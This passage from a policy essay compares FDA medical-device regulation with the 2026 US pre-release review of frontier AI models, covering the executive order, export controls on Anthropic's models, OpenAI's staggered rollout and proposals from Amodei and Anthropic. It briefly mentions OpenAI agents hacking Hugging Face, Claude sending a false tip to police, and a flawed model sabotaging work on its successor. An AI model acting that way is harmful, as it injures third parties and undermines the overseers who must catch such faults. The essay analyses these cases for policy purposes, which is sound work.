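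The hip company could copy that design. Its language model would conduct the conversation about symptoms and convert the patient's answers into a standard form, and fixed rules that surgeons had approved would determine the advice. The FDA could then check the rules line by line and use benchmarks mainly to evaluate the conversation. The model could still record a patient's symptoms incorrectly, but it couldn't add a treatment that wasn't in the rules.

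### What a general AI regulator could use

FDA's grid would work outside medicine with few changes. An agent that suggests a restaurant ranks low on both axes, while one that moves someone's savings without asking ranks high on both. A regulator could also adopt FDA's view that an instruction with a disclaimer is still an instruction. Confidential files on foundation models might be even more useful to a general regulator, because banking, education and health authorities could all consult the same file.

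Competence testing looks like the most promising idea, because society already uses licensing to approve general-purpose workers. A medical licence does not list the questions a doctor may answer. If a regulator could license an AI model in a similar way, it would not need to list the model's uses.

A medical exam is useful partly because examiners can assume that a person who passes will also notice when a patient is struggling to breathe, which they cannot assume about a model. The FDA's second stage is meant to catch models that pass exams but serve their users poorly, and it needs a specific patient group and setting.

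A regulator could use other professions' exams to test a model separately as a lawyer, an accountant or a teacher, but many of the things people ask chatbots about, such as whether to leave a partner, don't belong to any profession with an exam. Competence is also the wrong measure for dangerous abilities, because a high score means greater risk.

Even where an exam exists, someone has to set the pass mark for a particular group of people. Version B of the hip chatbot was the better choice if missing an emergency was at least as bad as 245 needless trips. If a general chatbot performed exactly as well, but only two in every 1,000 people who asked it about symptoms had an emergency, version B would be better only if missing an emergency was at least as bad as about 2,500 needless trips. A regulator that considered a missed emergency as bad as 1,000 needless trips would therefore choose version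 B for the hip patients and version A for the general chatbot's users.

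## The United States' pre-release review of frontier models in 2026

While FDA was working out how to test medical products built on general-purpose models, other parts of the US government had begun to review the models themselves. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might order a process under which new models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

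Hassett was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had shown it to only a handful of partner companies, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, and the White House wanted thorough testing before anyone else got it.

Hassett had compared the review to the strictest part of FDA's work, which the government had little capacity to match. The obvious tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. It had completed 40 evaluations and had agreements with five developers to test models before release. But it had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. FDA's annual budget is billions of dollars. CAISI could measure some of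 a model's capabilities, but nobody knew how to prove a model safe, which was Carpenter and Ezell's main objection to approval regulation for frontier AI.

Tech Policy Press noted that some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the comparison did not make it into the executive order, and both the May draft and the final text ruled out mandatory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, that some in the industry wanted 14, and that the signed version allows 30.

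### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a review with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
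3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden point out that companies that decline could still miss out on government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources and selection as a trusted partner.

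The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Unlike a drug under regulatory review, a model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous during the wait if power companies and banks can use it to find and patch security flaws in their own systems first.

The order also avoids the problem of intended use by starting from a hazard. The NSA can test whether a model can break into a computer without knowing what the model is for. But the threshold only determines which models enter the review. The order sets no standard for completing the review and doesn't specify what the government should do if it objects to what it finds during the 30 days, whereas the drug company in Hassett's comparison would know that it needed an approval.

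### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the agencies had finished designing the review. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

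The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was meant for general use. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass those safeguards by jailbreaking the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

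Anthropic promised more cooperation at the time of this truce, perhaps in return for it. It said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release and assign teams of researchers to the work. It also said it would develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for how serious a jailbreak is.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview to around 20 companies, although it had planned an open launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government who the participants were. Officials gave feedback on the names, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers had to be cleared before getting access. OpenAI said the top version had not reached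 the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

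### Whether this was licensing

People who disagree on most other AI policy questions have called the arrangement licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers as organizations, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

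*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. It argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the export controls turned every later request into a threat. When the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company had just watched its main rival lose its best products. As a hypothetical example of how a president could abuse the system, the article describes the government secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic one.

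The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

The White House is right that the order itself requires no licence, but the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic did legally require one to export its models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's post withdrawing the controls, which said that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. Bove also relays a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A company that refuses a voluntary request and then faces a compulsory order has good reason to agree to the next request.

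The evidence about GPT-5.6 is weaker. OpenAI disliked the limits and said they should not become the long-term default, but it agreed to them. Nobody has shown that the government would have punished a refusal, so I'd call this pressure rather than a licence.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to selected companies three days later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Companies had commented on a draft. According to Axios, however, they could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting and have had to rely largely on memory.

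Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Secure facilities hold a model during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, conduct the review. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

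That last request makes sense, because a test of an early version might miss abilities that later training adds. FDA likewise wants to test the finished product. The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters most for those models.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy helps the largest developers because the preview mostly excluded smaller and open-source companies. Companies that haven't seen the rules cannot easily prepare for the review, while their competitors who have seen them can.

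The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Around the end of that month, the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The framework apparently remains secret.

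### The review beside device regulation

The table compares what is publicly known about the review with FDA's treatment of devices.

| Element | Medical devices | Federal review of frontier models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined product | One device with a declared intended use | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks; no clear definition of either trait | Partly present |
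| Stated evidence standard | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a predicate | A classified benchmark for coverage; no public standard for release | Absent in public; otherwise unknown |
| Published decisions | Public lists and summaries of the evidence | None required, and the White House denies granting permission | Absent |
| Appeal | To senior FDA officials, then to the courts | The order creates no enforceable rights | Absent from the order; unknown in the framework |
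| Rules for updates | A new application or a change control plan | No public rule | Unknown |
| Monitoring | Injury and malfunction reports, inspections, recalls | No process for public incident reports | Partly absent; otherwise unknown |

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tests would help attackers, and the tests could end up in a model's training data. FDA also redacted the targets that ContaCT had to reach. But reviewers can keep the tests secret and still publish who judges the results, what happens when a model fails and how to complain, because none of that would help an attacker.

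The missing appeal matters more because the government used export controls in June. A device maker can challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from that law. Anthropic therefore had fewer legal options than a company whose stroke detector FDA had rejected, and it got its models back by negotiating.

The review has no public rule for updates, which could make it either very slow or nearly useless. If each update required a 30-day review, GPT-4o's five major updates would have meant 150 days of waiting. If the review covers only new models, a developer could pass it and then train the model to be much better at cyberattacks a month later. A change control plan would fit well because the government has already chosen the hazard to measure and could allow any update that kept the model's score on the cyber benchmark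 below an agreed limit.

Monitoring is the other serious gap. OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face when the administration finished the framework, but according to Axios, the final text has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. The framework may have a private channel for these reports, but the public would still depend on the company to disclose a similar breach.

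### Amodei's aviation model

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something more formal. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI is best compared to cars, airplanes or drugs, and that its regulator should resemble the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a frontier model that does not meet high safety standards.

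According to the essay, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that the risks were too poorly understood for detailed rules, which might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. It supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53 instead. Amodei thinks Mythos has since removed the doubt about cyber risk and that the same may soon happen with biological risk. He also thinks the most powerful systems may eventually need rules more like those for nuclear materials.

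The essay is much less favorable to FDA. Amodei complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates fail, and he wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He therefore wants a stricter regulator for AI and a faster one for the medicines AI helps to discover. Those positions are compatible if AI produces safer drugs, but that is a forecast, and regulators are pessimistic because they have watched promising drugs fail.

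Aviation regulation has some features that device regulation lacks. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design without reviewing each route it will fly, and separately licenses the pilots and airlines that use it. The independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator that certified the plane makes the final determination of what went wrong. Medical devices have no such investigator. An independent investigator would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, or after Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic investigated itself.

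The weakness of the analogy with aviation is that engineers know what load a wing must bear, but not yet what requirements a safe model must meet. *Certified Safe*, which also started from aviation, had to leave its list of those requirements to later research. Amodei makes this problem smaller by limiting the tests to four risks, but does not solve it.

### What Anthropic would put into law

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU uses the same compute threshold to presume high capability, while the money thresholds exclude small companies and universities. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based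 on capabilities may make more sense.

Developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three

An update would not automatically require a new system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. A developer would publish one when it publicly released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of the four areas. It would also need one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Every six months, it would publish a report on the risks of all its models, including any substantially riskier ones used only internally.

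This rule is sensible for the four risks. Including a trigger for weaker safeguards is better than looking only at capability, because a company could make a model much more dangerous by removing a filter. But the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have met neither condition, since sycophancy isn't one of the four risks.

An outside evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The FDA publishes its own reasoning about a device, but the public rarely gets a second expert opinion on the company's evidence. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases. It also suggests paying them from a common fund. The 737 MAX shows why evaluators' independence matters, because the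 FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

The framework is surprisingly cautious about blocking a model, given how firmly Amodei's essay calls for that power. It lists options instead of making a single recommendation. An agency might fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to identify a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator, rather than act on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to ask a court for the remedy.

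These limits address the complaint about Fable, since officials could not withdraw a model without disclosing their reasons, and a developer could get a quick hearing from a judge. They also make the regulator weaker than FDA. If the developer and its evaluator both concluded a model was safe, an agency bound by the first safeguard could not stop it, even if the agency's own scientists disagreed.

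Incident reporting would be only slightly broader than in California. Developers would have 15 days to report, and the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. But a loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face hack would probably remain outside the rule. Anthropic could have borrowed the FDA's test, which considers what would happen if a malfunction recurred.

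### A regulator run by the industry

The self-regulatory organization that the executive branch is considering would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines members' books, sets exams for the people who sell securities, and can fine or expel a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, and a firm can then go to court.

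Medical device regulation has no industry body through which companies write binding rules and pay for their own inspectors. Such a body is attractive for frontier AI because developers already have the expertise that a new federal agency would struggle to hire. It could also revise its tests every few months without waiting for Congress. It might write standards like the common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

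However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel a bad broker without much effect on the market. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten members. Each would have great influence over the rules, and expelling one would mean shutting down a product that millions of people use. FINRA's members also mostly endanger their own customers, who can complain or leave. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, so a board made up of developers and their customers would not represent them. The arrangement would also depend heavily on the supervising agency having enough experts to reject a weak rule, so the hiring problem would remain.

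### Pacing the frontier, and the charge of capture

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, the essay calls for evaluators inside the laboratories and for government power to block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor.

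Device law has no comparable wait. FDA's rules protect patients and don't stop a manufacturer from using one machine to design the next. The wait would make sense if a flawed model could pass its faults on to its successor, or sabotage the work, before anyone noticed. It would also cover the period of internal use that a review just before release misses. It would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to tell whether engineers were using the new model for research or for ordinary office work.

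David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. It also does not publish its models' weights, so it could obey an order to restrict a released model more easily than an open-weight developer could. Its rivals' leaders had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could mean either that the danger is real or that the biggest companies would all benefit.

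The details of Anthropic's June framework support the charge less well. The framework would place no obligations on a start-up until it was both training very large models and earning or spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Published reports and outside reviews would also help competitors and the public spot favorable treatment. The administration that Sacks advises let large developers comment on a draft of its own rules and has withheld the final version from the smaller companies that may one day have to follow them.
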